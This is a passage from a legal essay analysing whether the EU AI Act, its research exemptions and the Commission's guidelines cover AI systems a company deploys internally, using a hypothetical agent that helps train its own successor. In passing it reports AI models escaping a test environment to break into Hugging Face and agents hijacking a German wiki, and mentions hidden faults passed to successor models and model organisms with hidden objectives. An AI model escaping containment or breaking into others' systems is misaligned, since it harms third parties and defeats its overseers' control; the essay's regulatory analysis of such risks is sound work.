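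AI law uses this technique too. Recital 97 of the AI Act covers a provider that builds its own general-purpose model into its own system and then puts the system into service or makes it available on the market. Pistillo explains that the provider's duties for the model then apply in addition to its duties for the system. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code goes further for models that pose systemic risks, which are risks of harm on a very large scale. Signatories assess and reduce these risks throughout the model's lifecycle, and may proceed with development, market release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

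If the example agent's model falls within the Code's scope, the company does not have to decide whether the midday programming is development or deployment, because the same condition applies to both. Combining the duties does not settle whether a purely internal model is covered at all.

Combining the two sets of duties also fails when they conflict. Suppose one rule required developers to delete test data at the end of an experiment, while another required operators to keep records of everything a system did. The company could not obey both rules for the agent's afternoon grading, so legislators or courts would have to decide which one prevailed. Such conflicts are possible, but a duty to assess risk during development is compatible with a duty to monitor a system in use.

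Exemptions are a more serious problem. A company can comply with two duties at once, but it cannot be both exempt from a duty and subject to it. If research is exempt and operational use is regulated, the law has to specify what happens to a system that does both. So the second step is correct for research exemptions, though wrong for most duties.

Legislators can write a rule that gives a clear result even for such a system. The AI Act's research exemption covers a system only if scientific research is the "sole purpose" for which the company built and uses it. The example agent fails this test because it also repairs customer software, which is not research, so no one needs to calculate how much of its day goes to each purpose. The company could split the three jobs among separate systems and claim the exemption only for those that work on the successor. The question would then be whether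 that work counts as scientific research, but the rule clearly excludes the agent as described. Like the recipient test, this rule is a counterexample to the fourth step.

### Lathes and compilers

People have long used tools to make other tools. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and programmers often use one version to build the next. Both tools are in operation and part of development at the same time, yet neither has required a special legal category.

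This objection fits the general pattern Bennett Moses finds. Most new technology is easy to classify. A car with electric windows, for example, is still a vehicle under traffic rules written before electric windows existed. She repeats a story in which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

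The law has had little trouble with lathes because the relevant duties don't depend on what a lathe makes. A lathe must be safe for its operator whether it cuts bicycle parts or parts for another lathe. The new lathe is a separate product, with its own assessment by its manufacturer. Lawyers could treat the example agent the same way, with one set of duties for the agent at work and another for its successor.

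Heavy reliance on a tool does not make it hard to classify, even if AI companies rely on their systems far more than other companies rely on their tools. A software company that writes its products in a compiled language depends on a compiler for all the machine code it ships, and compilers are not hard to classify. Heavy reliance can mean that a fault in the tool would have wide effects, which is a reason to regulate the tool carefully under whichever category it belongs to.

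Speed doesn't distinguish the cases either. If AI is making development faster, authorities have less time to notice a problem, which may justify more frequent checks. But just as a faster lathe is still a lathe, an agent that finishes in an hour what used to take a week is still the same kind of system.

The risk that a tool will pass hidden faults to its successor is also not new. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could tamper with a compiler so that it inserted a secret weakness into later versions of itself, even though their source code looked clean. An AI agent might do something similar without anyone planning it, which makes the risk harder to predict but does not determine whether the agent is in development or in use.

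The reply that holds is that the example agent itself changes. A lathe that cuts parts for a new lathe stays the same apart from wear, and version 10 of a compiler is unchanged after it produces version 11. But the agent's afternoon grading contributes to the weekly update, so using the agent helps change it. An assessor who examined it in January could find a noticeably different agent in March, partly because of work the agent had done in February.

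This difference is narrower than it may first appear. The morning repair and the midday programming are much like the work of a lathe or compiler, and only the grading feeds back into the agent. Even that feedback comes in steps, because each weekly update produces a new set of weights that the company can save and number. Product-safety law already applies to each individual machine rather than to the model line, so it could treat every saved version as a separate product. The company would then have to assess 52 products a year, plus the variants. That might be too much work to be practical, but it would be clear which object the law was classifying. A company that froze its agent for six months at a time would have even less reason to claim that the agent was unlike a compiler.

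### The cost of a line in the wrong place

Wherever legislators draw the line, they will misclassify some systems. Kwon and Casper warn that a line drawn too narrowly could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, while one drawn too broadly would create loopholes that companies could exploit. Their warning makes most sense if the line marks which research is exempt, since a broad exemption would also release systems that were doing ordinary company work under the name of research.

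Some error of this kind is unavoidable. In Bennett Moses' terms, a rule can be over-inclusive, covering harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. The ban on vehicles in a park can be both. It would stop an imaginary "bubble car" that made no noise or pollution and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, but might permit a noisy hover car that flew above the grass. A rule against disturbing other visitors would match its purpose more closely, but people would find it harder to know in advance what it allowed.

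Kwon and Casper don't estimate which error would do more harm, and the answer depends largely on what the duty requires. If the example agent's developer only had to send an authority a short confidential report every three months, a narrow research exemption would take up a few hours of its researchers' time. If the law required a full conformity assessment before each experiment, the same exemption could end small studies, including studies of whether the agent is safe.

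## EU law on AI systems that a company builds for its own use

The AI Act never mentions internal deployment. Whether it covers a system like the example agent depends on terms that EU legislators took from product law, which mostly deals with goods that manufacturers make for sale. Pistillo has analysed each of those terms. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the first version of his analysis, which he revised in May 2026 as a chapter of a legal commentary. In both versions, he calls the question open but concludes that the Act can plausibly be read to cover most internal deployment.

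Article 2(1) lists whom the Act binds. Three entries matter here:

- providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, or that place general-purpose AI models on the market there;
- deployers of AI systems that have their place of establishment in the Union or are located there;
- providers and deployers of AI systems in other countries, if someone uses the system's output in the Union.

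Pistillo finds four routes to internal systems in these entries, because the first entry contains two separate triggers. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed none of these routes, so Pistillo's arguments still apply to the law in force. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions and deletions in the text, shows no change to Article 2(1) or to the definitions of placing on the market, making available and putting into service. Eduverse's copy of the consolidated version of 27 July has the same wording.

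### Putting a system into service for the developer's own use

Article 3(11) offers the most direct route to applying the AI Act to internal systems, because it defines putting into service to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". The definition of a provider includes foreign developers, and the definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company. The Act doesn't define "supply", but Pistillo infers from the Blue Guide and other EU product laws that it means making a system available. On that reading, a developer that gives its staff in the Union access to an internal agent would be putting the agent into service.

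The words "own use" most naturally describe a system that a company builds and runs itself. Some product laws already apply to a similar case, such as a press that a factory builds in its own workshop. A company might object that supply takes two parties, so it can't supply a system to itself. "Own use" would then have to mean something narrower, such as a system that a company commissions from a contractor and runs itself, but nothing in the definition limits the words to that case.

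The meaning of "in the Union" is less certain, as Pistillo acknowledges. Suppose the engineers work in Dublin while the agent runs in a data centre in Texas. The company has put the agent into service in the Union if use takes place where the people are, but not if it takes place where the computer is. Pistillo assumes the former, giving the example of an internal system that a developer opens to staff in its EU offices. That is probably right, since someone in Dublin who visits a website hosted in Texas is, in the ordinary sense of the word, using it in Dublin.

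A company can also start using a model before training ends. Anthropic's staff, for example, were working with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. A model used this way may already be part of a system in service, and the Act's exemption for research and testing lasts only until a system enters service or reaches the market.

### A broad reading of "placing on the market"

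Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), a system counts as placed on the market only if someone supplies it on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo argues that a developer's own business could count as commercial activity. He cites the Blue Guide, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. He also cites the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation, which defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in the operator's or trader's own business. On this reading, a developer places an internal system on the market when it makes the system available to its EU staff for their work.

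People don't ordinarily say that a company places a tool on the market when it gives the tool to an employee, and Pistillo accepts that his reading may not fit the natural meaning of the words. His reading would also mean that "putting into service" adds almost nothing except uses outside business. He also points out that the definitions differ, since one refers to use "in the Union" and the other to use "on the Union market".

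His two authorities also support the opposing view. Under the Blue Guide, placing a product on the market requires at least two parties and generally does not cover products made for one's own use. The deforestation regulation shows that EU legislators can include use in one's own business in a definition of commercial activity when they want to. In the AI Act, they included "own use" in the definition of putting into service but not in the definition of placing on the market.

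This route is weak and largely unnecessary for AI systems, since Article 3(11) leads to the same result. It matters more for general-purpose models, because Article 2(1)(a) covers their providers only when they place the models on the market.

### Users and outputs in the Union

EU law defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The definition doesn't require somebody else to have built the system, so a developer can be the deployer of its own agent. Pistillo suggests that a foreign company's technical staff in the EU could qualify as deployers if they use an internal coding agent built overseas. This seems doubtful for individual employees, who normally use such a tool under their employer's authority.

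The company is more likely to be the deployer, and the Act covers it as one if it is established or located in the Union. An Irish subsidiary that employs the engineers clearly meets this test. An American company whose only European presence is two programmers working from home in Lisbon would have a better argument that it doesn't. Applying the Act to the company as a deployer avoids any dispute about the meaning of "supply" or "market", but the company is then responsible only as a deployer, and the Act puts most of its requirements on providers.

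Pistillo's last route concerns output, which under recital 12 includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. He imagines a company that builds a highly capable system outside the EU, uses it there to speed up AI research, and sends the results to its staff in the EU, who use them in their work. Article 2(1)(c) seems to apply, because the system can be outside the EU as long as its output is used in the EU.

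A developer becomes a provider only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the definitions of both acts refer to the Union. A company that has done neither in the Union may not be a provider. It would still be a deployer, because the definition of that role has no geographical limit.

It is also unclear how directly an output must be used in the Union for the Act to apply. An agent in California might fix a fault in a program that helps run a service for a customer in Paris, who would then be using the agent's code only indirectly. If indirect use were enough, the Act would apply to software companies anywhere in the world whose programmers used AI and whose products had European users. The wording more naturally covers cases where someone in the Union receives the agent's report or runs its code.

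### How a general-purpose model could come within the Act

General-purpose models need separate treatment because Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting them into service. A developer that puts its agent into service could argue that the rules for models don't apply because it has never placed the underlying model on the market. Article 3(63) gives this argument some support, since its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

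Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and then makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo argues that a model can do little for a research team until someone gives it tools, permissions and access to computers, which makes it part of a system. He cites AlphaEvolve as an example. Once a developer puts such a system into service for its own use, under the recital, the model inside it also counts as placed on the market. A model that nobody has built into a system would stay outside the Act until its release, but Pistillo thinks few useful internal models are in that position.

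Pistillo also argues that any other result would distort enforcement, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrower, usually less capable models but not those built on the most capable ones. This assumes that if the Act doesn't cover a model, it doesn't cover a system built on it either. But the rules for systems could still apply even if the rules for models didn't. Pistillo himself mentions another reply. The commentators Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems, so EU legislators may have accepted the difference.

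The argument's weak point is that it relies on a recital. Recitals explain an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they cannot override those articles. Pistillo relies on that limit elsewhere, when he rejects a reading of recital 109 because it would depart from Article 2(6). A developer could use the same limit against him here, arguing that Article 3(9) requires supply on the Union market, that giving a model to one's own engineers is not supply on that market, and that a recital cannot make up for the missing element.

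The Commission could reply that recital 97 clarifies the definition without contradicting it, because "making available on the market" is open to interpretation and the recital shows how the legislators expected the phrase to apply to a model inside a system. That seems the better argument when the system is on sale. It is weaker when the company only uses the system internally, because then neither the model nor the system has reached a market in the ordinary sense.

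### The exception for internal processes

A regulator that relies on recital 97 must also account for its exception for internal use. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", on two conditions. The company must not need those processes to provide a product or service to outsiders, and the use must not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this part of the recital only in a footnote, but it may determine the outcome of more cases than the sentence he relies on.

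Both conditions must hold. An internal chatbot that helps staff find a free meeting room probably meets them. A model that screens job applicants does not, because it affects the applicants' rights, even if recruitment is not essential to the company's products. A research agent could also fail the condition on rights if it sorted customers' private conversations into training data. The example agent's practice questions would not raise this problem if they contained nothing about real people.

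The European Commission has turned this exception into a positive rule. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) list ways to place a model on the market, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reproduces the list. Most of the entries involve somebody outside the company, such as providing the model through an API (an interface through which other programs can call the model), a public repository, a copy on a customer's own infrastructure, or a mobile app. The last entry is use in an internal process, if that process is essential to a product or service that the company provides to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union.

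The guidelines go further than the recital. The recital excludes inessential internal use, but that doesn't mean all essential internal use amounts to placing a model on the market. Under the recital, the model must also be part of a system that its provider has made available or put into service. The guidelines list internal use as a separate example, so it could cover a model that nobody had built into a system. The guidelines also refer to people "in the Union", a limit that doesn't appear in the recital's exception.

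According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that ignored the last example would be relying on the Court to eventually disagree with the Commission.

### Is building the next product essential to providing it?

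The example agent's morning job, fixing the code that serves the company's customers, is fairly easy to classify as "essential for providing a product", because a company can't provide an online service without working code. Its midday job is writing part of the program that will train its successor, and for that job the phrase can have at least two meanings.

On a narrow reading, a process is essential if customers would lose the present service without it. The company could stop training the successor and keep selling its existing model, so the midday programming is not essential. The word "providing" supports this reading, since it most naturally refers to supplying something that exists. The company might also abandon the successor or keep it, too, for internal use, in which case there would be no product for the training to be essential to.

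On a broad reading, development is essential to providing a product because nobody can provide one without first developing it. The recital's wording supports this reading, since the test is whether the internal process is essential, not whether the company needed AI to carry it out. A developer therefore couldn't avoid this conclusion by showing that its engineers could have written the training program by hand.

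But the broad reading, taken far enough, would leave little of the exception. A company also has to pay its staff, rent offices and raise money before it can provide anything. If all of that counted as essential, the exception might cover only the chatbot that finds meeting rooms. One way to limit the reading would be to count only processes that directly shape what the customer receives, which would include writing training code and grading training data but not payroll. This limit is sensible, but it appears in neither the recital nor the Commission's published example.

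According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the European Commission promised in questions and answers accompanying the EU's Code of Practice that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, would clarify how the duties apply during development. The law firm found no significant explanation in the Commission's guidelines.

A company with a mixed-use agent can't gain much from the uncertainty. The exception covers a model used for *purely* internal processes that are not essential, and the example agent's morning repairs are enough to disqualify its model. The same is probably true of many real systems. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's production code, and it would be hard to call all of that work inessential to the company's services.

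The uncertainty matters for a company that keeps one model only for research. That model might never be used in a customer-facing program, yet it might influence the next release more than any other system at the company. On the narrow reading, the exception would cover it.

### The example agent with and without EU staff

Suppose an American company has developed the example agent and some of its engineers use it from an EU office. Then suppose the company closes the office but keeps selling its services to European customers.

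| Route | Engineers in the EU use the agent | Nobody in the EU uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Putting into service for own use | Probably applies | Does not apply, because there is no own use in the Union |
| Placing the system on the market, read broadly | Arguable, but weak | Weaker still |
| Deployer in the Union | Applies if the company or the subsidiary that employs the engineers is established or located there | Does not apply if the company has no other presence there |
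| Output used in the Union | Covers work that copies of the agent do abroad and the engineers use | Depends on whether code behind a service for European customers counts |
| Model treated as placed on the market | Follows from the first route under recital 97, since the repairs defeat the exception | Depends on the Commission's example of essential internal processes |

If the company has an EU office, its best defence would be to challenge the recital. If it doesn't, it has several defences, but a limit on the output route matters more than any of them. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers of AI *systems* and doesn't mention general-purpose models. Even if the repaired code counted as output used in the Union, that would bring the agent under the rules for systems without making the model subject to the rules for models.

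The Commission would then have to rely on its own example of an internal process that is essential for serving third parties. The agent's repairs are part of such a process, and some of the third parties are in the Union. But the law applies only if the company places the model on the Union market. Orrick notes that the final guidelines tie every example to that market, so having European customers might not be enough if the company uses the model in California.

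A company could therefore change its legal position by ending a few Dublin engineers' access to the agent. The agent would still do the same work with the same permissions, and a mistake in its training code would affect the successor just as much. The models that broke into Hugging Face could have done so regardless of where their developers worked.

The company would have less room to argue that the Act doesn't cover its internal use if it later released the agent's own model in the EU. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The duties then continue through later development, deployment and use. If a model spends six months inside the company before release, those months are part of the life cycle of a model that the Act clearly covers.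 It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is never released.

### What the Act would require of an internal agent

The Act can cover an AI system and still change very little for its developer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* divides these into AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Writing software and training models are not on that list. The high-risk duties also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

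The agent could become high-risk if the company also used it for another purpose, such as ranking engineers for promotion, which could fall under the employment category. But the assessment would then concern the ranking of employees, and the agent's power to alter training runs would be mostly irrelevant. The Act's other rules for systems add little, because an ordinary research agent would not break them. The transparency rules cover duties such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and the bans cover practices such as social scoring.

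The duties that matter would come from the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, as an indication that a model able to generate language is general-purpose. The FAQ lists four main duties for its provider:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
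- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

For a model that only its developer uses, the second duty has no obvious recipient. The fourth would require the company to publish a summary even if it had never announced the model. A developer could argue from this that the rules were meant for models on sale. The Commission could answer that the public summary protects copyright holders, whose works may have been used to train the model whether or not anyone can buy access to it.

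The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models in capability, which puts it in this class. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These duties would make a real difference to the example agent's developer, and they address several of the dangers METR identified in internal models, including theft and unintended behaviour.

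The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Either can happen during training, long before release. But the FAQ elsewhere describes the notification duty as concerning systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market", so it is unclear whether a company must notify the Commission if it never plans to release the model. If the recital 97 argument succeeds, internal use would count as placing the model on the market, and the duty would apply.

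A provider can also argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class because a model with a few hundred users inside one company has little "reach". The definition of systemic risk includes effects on the Union market that result from a model's reach, but actual or reasonably foreseeable harm is an alternative basis. An internal agent that can break into other companies' computers could meet the second basis without having any customers.

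### Enforcement since August 2026

The question became more pressing on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The power to evaluate models before release doesn't establish that the law covers a model with no planned release.

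Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may apply to models that companies never release, so companies can't assume that in-house models are out of scope. This is close to Pistillo's conclusion, though much still depends on interpretation. The Hugging Face incident is a concrete case, and Andrš cites the technical report in which OpenAI stated that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human involvement, because this often happens through internal deployment.

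The think tank cep reads the Act differently. Its paper *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, and concludes that the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a system is placed on the market is an obstacle to applying the Act. The two positions depend partly on different facts. If OpenAI was only testing the model, cep's argument is strong. If its staff were already using the model for research in the Union, OpenAI may have put it into service as part of a system, even though the incident occurred during a test.

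OpenAI has reported to the EU authorities, but its reports don't settle whether the AI Act covers internal models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that the company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. They consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. The breach involved a version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal model. If OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, it could have had a duty to report whether or not the Act covered the internal model. That basis for reporting would not exist if an incident involved only an internal model.

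The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a second report, about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was filed under. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A company can file a report as a signatory, as a precaution or because it accepts that the law applies, so the filing alone doesn't establish OpenAI's reason.

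Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should update the Act itself. The debate, which MLex (2026) described in September, centres on the exemption for research, testing and development. It explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a test environment that its developer believed was closed.

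## EU research exemptions and AI that does research

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts work on an AI system before anyone puts it to use. Article 2(6) separately exempts certain finished systems that do research. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) call these the development-phase exemption and the scientific-use exemption, because the Act does not name them. Article 3(63) adds an exception to the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

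| Provision | What it leaves out | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development activity on any AI system or model | When the system or model enters service or reaches the market; it never covers testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models, including their output, with scientific research and development as their only purpose | When they have another purpose |
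| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping | When the provider places the model on the market |

### Work on a system before its first use

Article 2(8) doesn't require the work to be scientific, so a company building a chatbot for sale can rely on it as much as a university can. Pistillo stresses that Article 2(8) concerns research *on* an AI system, whereas Article 2(6) concerns research that an AI system carries out.

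During the example agent's midday programming, Article 2(8) therefore covers the work on the successor, which nobody is using yet. If "own use" includes use by the developer's staff in the Union, the agent itself is already in service, and the exemption does not cover it. The weekly updates don't change this, because the engineers are using this week's version even if next week's is still in development.

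It is less clear how much of development the exemption covers. Pistillo lists planning and early experiments, pre-training, and the later training that improves the base model, and concludes that Article 2(8) could cover all of these or only some. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a general-purpose model's life cycle, and its provider's duties, begin with the large pre-training run. Both could hold if the duties arise when the model reaches the market and then also apply to how the company developed it. A company can compile documentation later from its records, but it cannot go back and reduce risks during training, so this solution works poorly for duties of the second kind.

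According to Meszaros and colleagues, the exemption never covers testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. They add that the Act doesn't define "real-world conditions". They imagine a diagnostic system that records data in a hospital room and sends it to the developer, without showing doctors its predictions. This may still be real-world testing, because the developer is trying the system out for its intended purpose. If the developer were only checking the hardware or the data connection, the work might remain exempt.

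A two-week trial of the example agent on the live code behind the company's customer service would raise the same question. Repairing that code is part of the agent's intended purpose, and mistakes could affect real customers, so the trial looks more like real-world testing than laboratory work. The Hugging Face incident fits the definition of real-world testing less well. OpenAI was testing hacking abilities, presumably not the models' intended purpose, and did not mean to test them outside a closed environment. The exemption would still apply if it depends on what the developer planned, but probably not if it depends on the actual conditions of the test.

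The carve-out in Article 3(63) also ends when a model is placed on the market, but it is unclear whether the model must be used only for research before then. The article covers models used for research, development or prototyping, while recital 97 refers to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. A model that writes training code and also answers staff questions about holidays is used for research, though not solely. Its developer could claim the carve-out on the article's wording alone, but would have to argue that a recital cannot add a condition to an article. In any case, the carve-out ends if internal use of a system containing the model counts as placing the model on the market.

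### Systems with research as their only purpose

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone has specifically developed them and put them into service. The exemption has two conditions, one about why the developer built the system and one about how people use it. A system that a university builds to analyse cancer images in its laboratory, and never uses to diagnose patients, meets both. Meszaros and colleagues contrast this with a lung-cancer program that a university buys from a company and uses only for research. That program is not exempt, because the company built it for diagnosis. Recital 25 supports this result, since it keeps under the Act "any other AI system" that people may use for research.

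A system with mixed purposes does not qualify for the exemption, however a court defines science, and Pistillo's narrow reading is strongest on this point. The example agent does not qualify because it also repairs customer software. Many of the internal systems that AI companies have described, including Claude, have mixed purposes too and would not qualify.

The word "sole" is harder to apply when plans change. Suppose developers begin building a system to detect melanoma in hospital patients, but halfway through decide to finish it purely for research. Under a literal reading of Article 2(6), the system does not qualify for the exemption because it was originally intended for clinical use. Meszaros and colleagues consider that illogical and class the case as unclear. They also ask whether a research system that later proves commercially valuable loses its exemption retroactively. Ending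 the exemption on the day of the new use would be more natural, since the system met both conditions until then. But an authority would need evidence of what the developer originally intended, and for an internal system most of that evidence is in the company's own files.

A strict reading also burdens people who are not trying to avoid the law. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act could bind AI researchers more often than people assume, and that its documentation and compliance duties could hinder science. Meszaros and colleagues add that some public funders require universities to work with companies, even on projects with no obvious application. Researchers in such a partnership may not know whether their work will lead to a product.

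### The comparison with chemicals law

A system that does only research can still fail to qualify for the exemption in Article 2(6) if the research isn't "scientific", which the Act doesn't define. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented" research separately and excludes it from the Act only until the resulting system is put into service or placed on the market. From this, Pistillo infers that scientific research in Article 2(6) means research that is not product-oriented.

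The inference is reasonable but goes beyond the text. The sentence about product-oriented research concerns research *on* AI systems, which is the subject of Article 2(8). It suggests that the legislators saw a difference between the two kinds of research, but it doesn't show that an AI system helping to develop a product can never be doing scientific research.

Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, for the missing definitions. REACH also separates the two kinds of research and exempts the scientific kind from some of its obligations. It defines scientific research and development as scientific experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency, which helps administer REACH, describes this in its guidance as work at laboratory scale. Controlled conditions mean that researchers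 limit people's exposure to the substance, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle it and collecting the waste.

REACH defines product-oriented research as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's examples include scaling up or improving a production process in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. A chemist who mixes a few grams of a new solvent under a fume hood is doing scientific research, while a company that runs factory trials to increase the solvent's yield is doing product-oriented research.

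Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose. By these criteria, scientific research in AI would be small, contained work that does not directly aim to improve AI capabilities, products or the training process.

Purpose is not clearly part of the REACH test. The definition of scientific research limits quantity and exposure but does not mention purpose, so a company testing a few grams of glue in its laboratory could apparently qualify even if it hoped to sell the glue. REACH also describes product-oriented research as "scientific development", so scientific and product-oriented research are not opposites in chemicals law. Pistillo notes that REACH doesn't appear to settle which of his two measures should take priority. That would matter for a small, well-contained experiment whose results a company plans to use in its next model.

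Scale is also a difficult criterion, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Computing power, the number of running copies and the system's permissions are all candidates, but each would give different results. Much work that is undoubtedly science is also very large. Pistillo mentions the Large Hadron Collider, where one collaboration had about 3,000 authors, and says the most advanced future AI systems could arguably support projects of that size.

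Controlled conditions are the most useful part of the comparison because they relate to a reason for the exemption. An accident does less harm if researchers contain the experiment properly, and Pistillo suggests this may be why the law regulates scientific research more lightly. For an AI system, containment could mean running it on an isolated computer and denying it permission to alter live software or start large training runs. Developers can be wrong about whether a system is contained, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

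### Three systems under the two measures

A model built only for an interpretability study is the easiest case. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network's internal calculations produce its answers. In one study that Pistillo describes, OpenAI trained models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made their calculations easier to separate. The models were small and had no evident role in a product, so they satisfy both measures. So do "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a flaw, such as a hidden objective, to study whether audits can find it or training can remove it.

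These examples may hardly need Article 2(6), however. The model in such a study is more an object of study than a research tool, and if nobody ever puts it into service, Article 2(8) already covers the work on it. Article 2(6) matters more for a finished system that carries out the study, such as an agent that a laboratory builds only to run interpretability experiments. The agent's exemption would become doubtful if the laboratory also used it to check each commercial model before release, because the agent would then be part of product testing, even though the method was the same.

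AlphaEvolve fails on both measures. Google uses its results to run data centres and speed up Gemini's training, and Pistillo cites making better use of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, as a product-oriented aim. A similar case in the chemicals agency's guidance is the improvement of a full-scale production process. Google also offers AlphaEvolve to customers, so research is not its sole purpose either. Google could set aside one copy for unsolved problems in mathematics, but it would face the same difficulty as the lung-cancer program because Google did not build AlphaEvolve specifically for such research.

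The example agent's three jobs are harder to classify, although the customer repairs already rule out the exemption. The midday programming improves the training process, so it is product-oriented on this reading. The afternoon grading partly checks quality, and the chemicals agency counts monitoring and routine quality control at laboratory scale as scientific research. But the company trains its models on the best answers, and the agent has permission to edit live code and start training jobs. The grading might qualify as scientific research if the company did it in isolation and discarded the answers.

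If the company built a second agent that worked only on the successor, the two measures would decide the outcome. That agent would have a single purpose, so the word "sole" could no longer disqualify the company from the exemption. Under Pistillo's reading, the company would still not qualify, because improving the successor is product-oriented research.

The company might also have to show that the two agents were really separate. Meszaros and colleagues describe a developer that splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, submits one for real-world testing and keeps two in the laboratory, where they benefit indirectly from the live data. They doubt that such methods would succeed. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, systems split in a similar way are assessed as a whole when they serve one high-risk purpose together.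 The guidelines concern classification, not the research exemptions, but an authority could apply the same reasoning to two agents that constantly passed work to each other.

### The broader meaning in data protection law

EU data protection law gives the company a better argument. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. If the AI Act's research exemption were read the same way, it could cover a company's work on its next model. Pistillo cites Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* as an example of scholarship that draws a parallel between the two laws. He also observes that the GDPR doesn't mention scale in describing scientific research, which counts against carrying over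 the one-tonne limit.

The GDPR's reading is narrower in practice than recital 159 suggests. In guidelines that went out for consultation in April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), reserves the special rules for "genuinely scientific" research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out the board's six factors:

- a methodical and systematic approach;
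- adherence to ethical standards;
- results that others can verify;
- researchers who can make scientific choices independently;
- an aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing;
- a potential contribution to scientific knowledge, or a new application of it.

A project that meets all six is presumed to be scientific. If it misses one, the organisation has to justify why it still qualifies. A project with a commercial motive can still qualify. The board gives the example of a start-up that studies bias in AI models with a university, publishes the results after peer review and may also profit from them. Legal 500 concludes that a documented test of a new training method has a stronger claim than routine product optimisation.

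The agent that works only on the successor would have difficulty satisfying these factors. Its experiments may be methodical and even novel, but if the company keeps the results secret, they are hard to verify and add little to society's knowledge. The board allows for trade secrets but still expects a research project to reconcile them with some sharing of results. Under both readings, therefore, much of the routine work inside AI companies is not scientific research.

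Suppose a company tests a new training method openly, publishes its findings and then uses the method in its next model. This work is probably scientific research under the GDPR, despite the commercial benefit, but on Pistillo's reading it is product-oriented because it aims to improve the training process.

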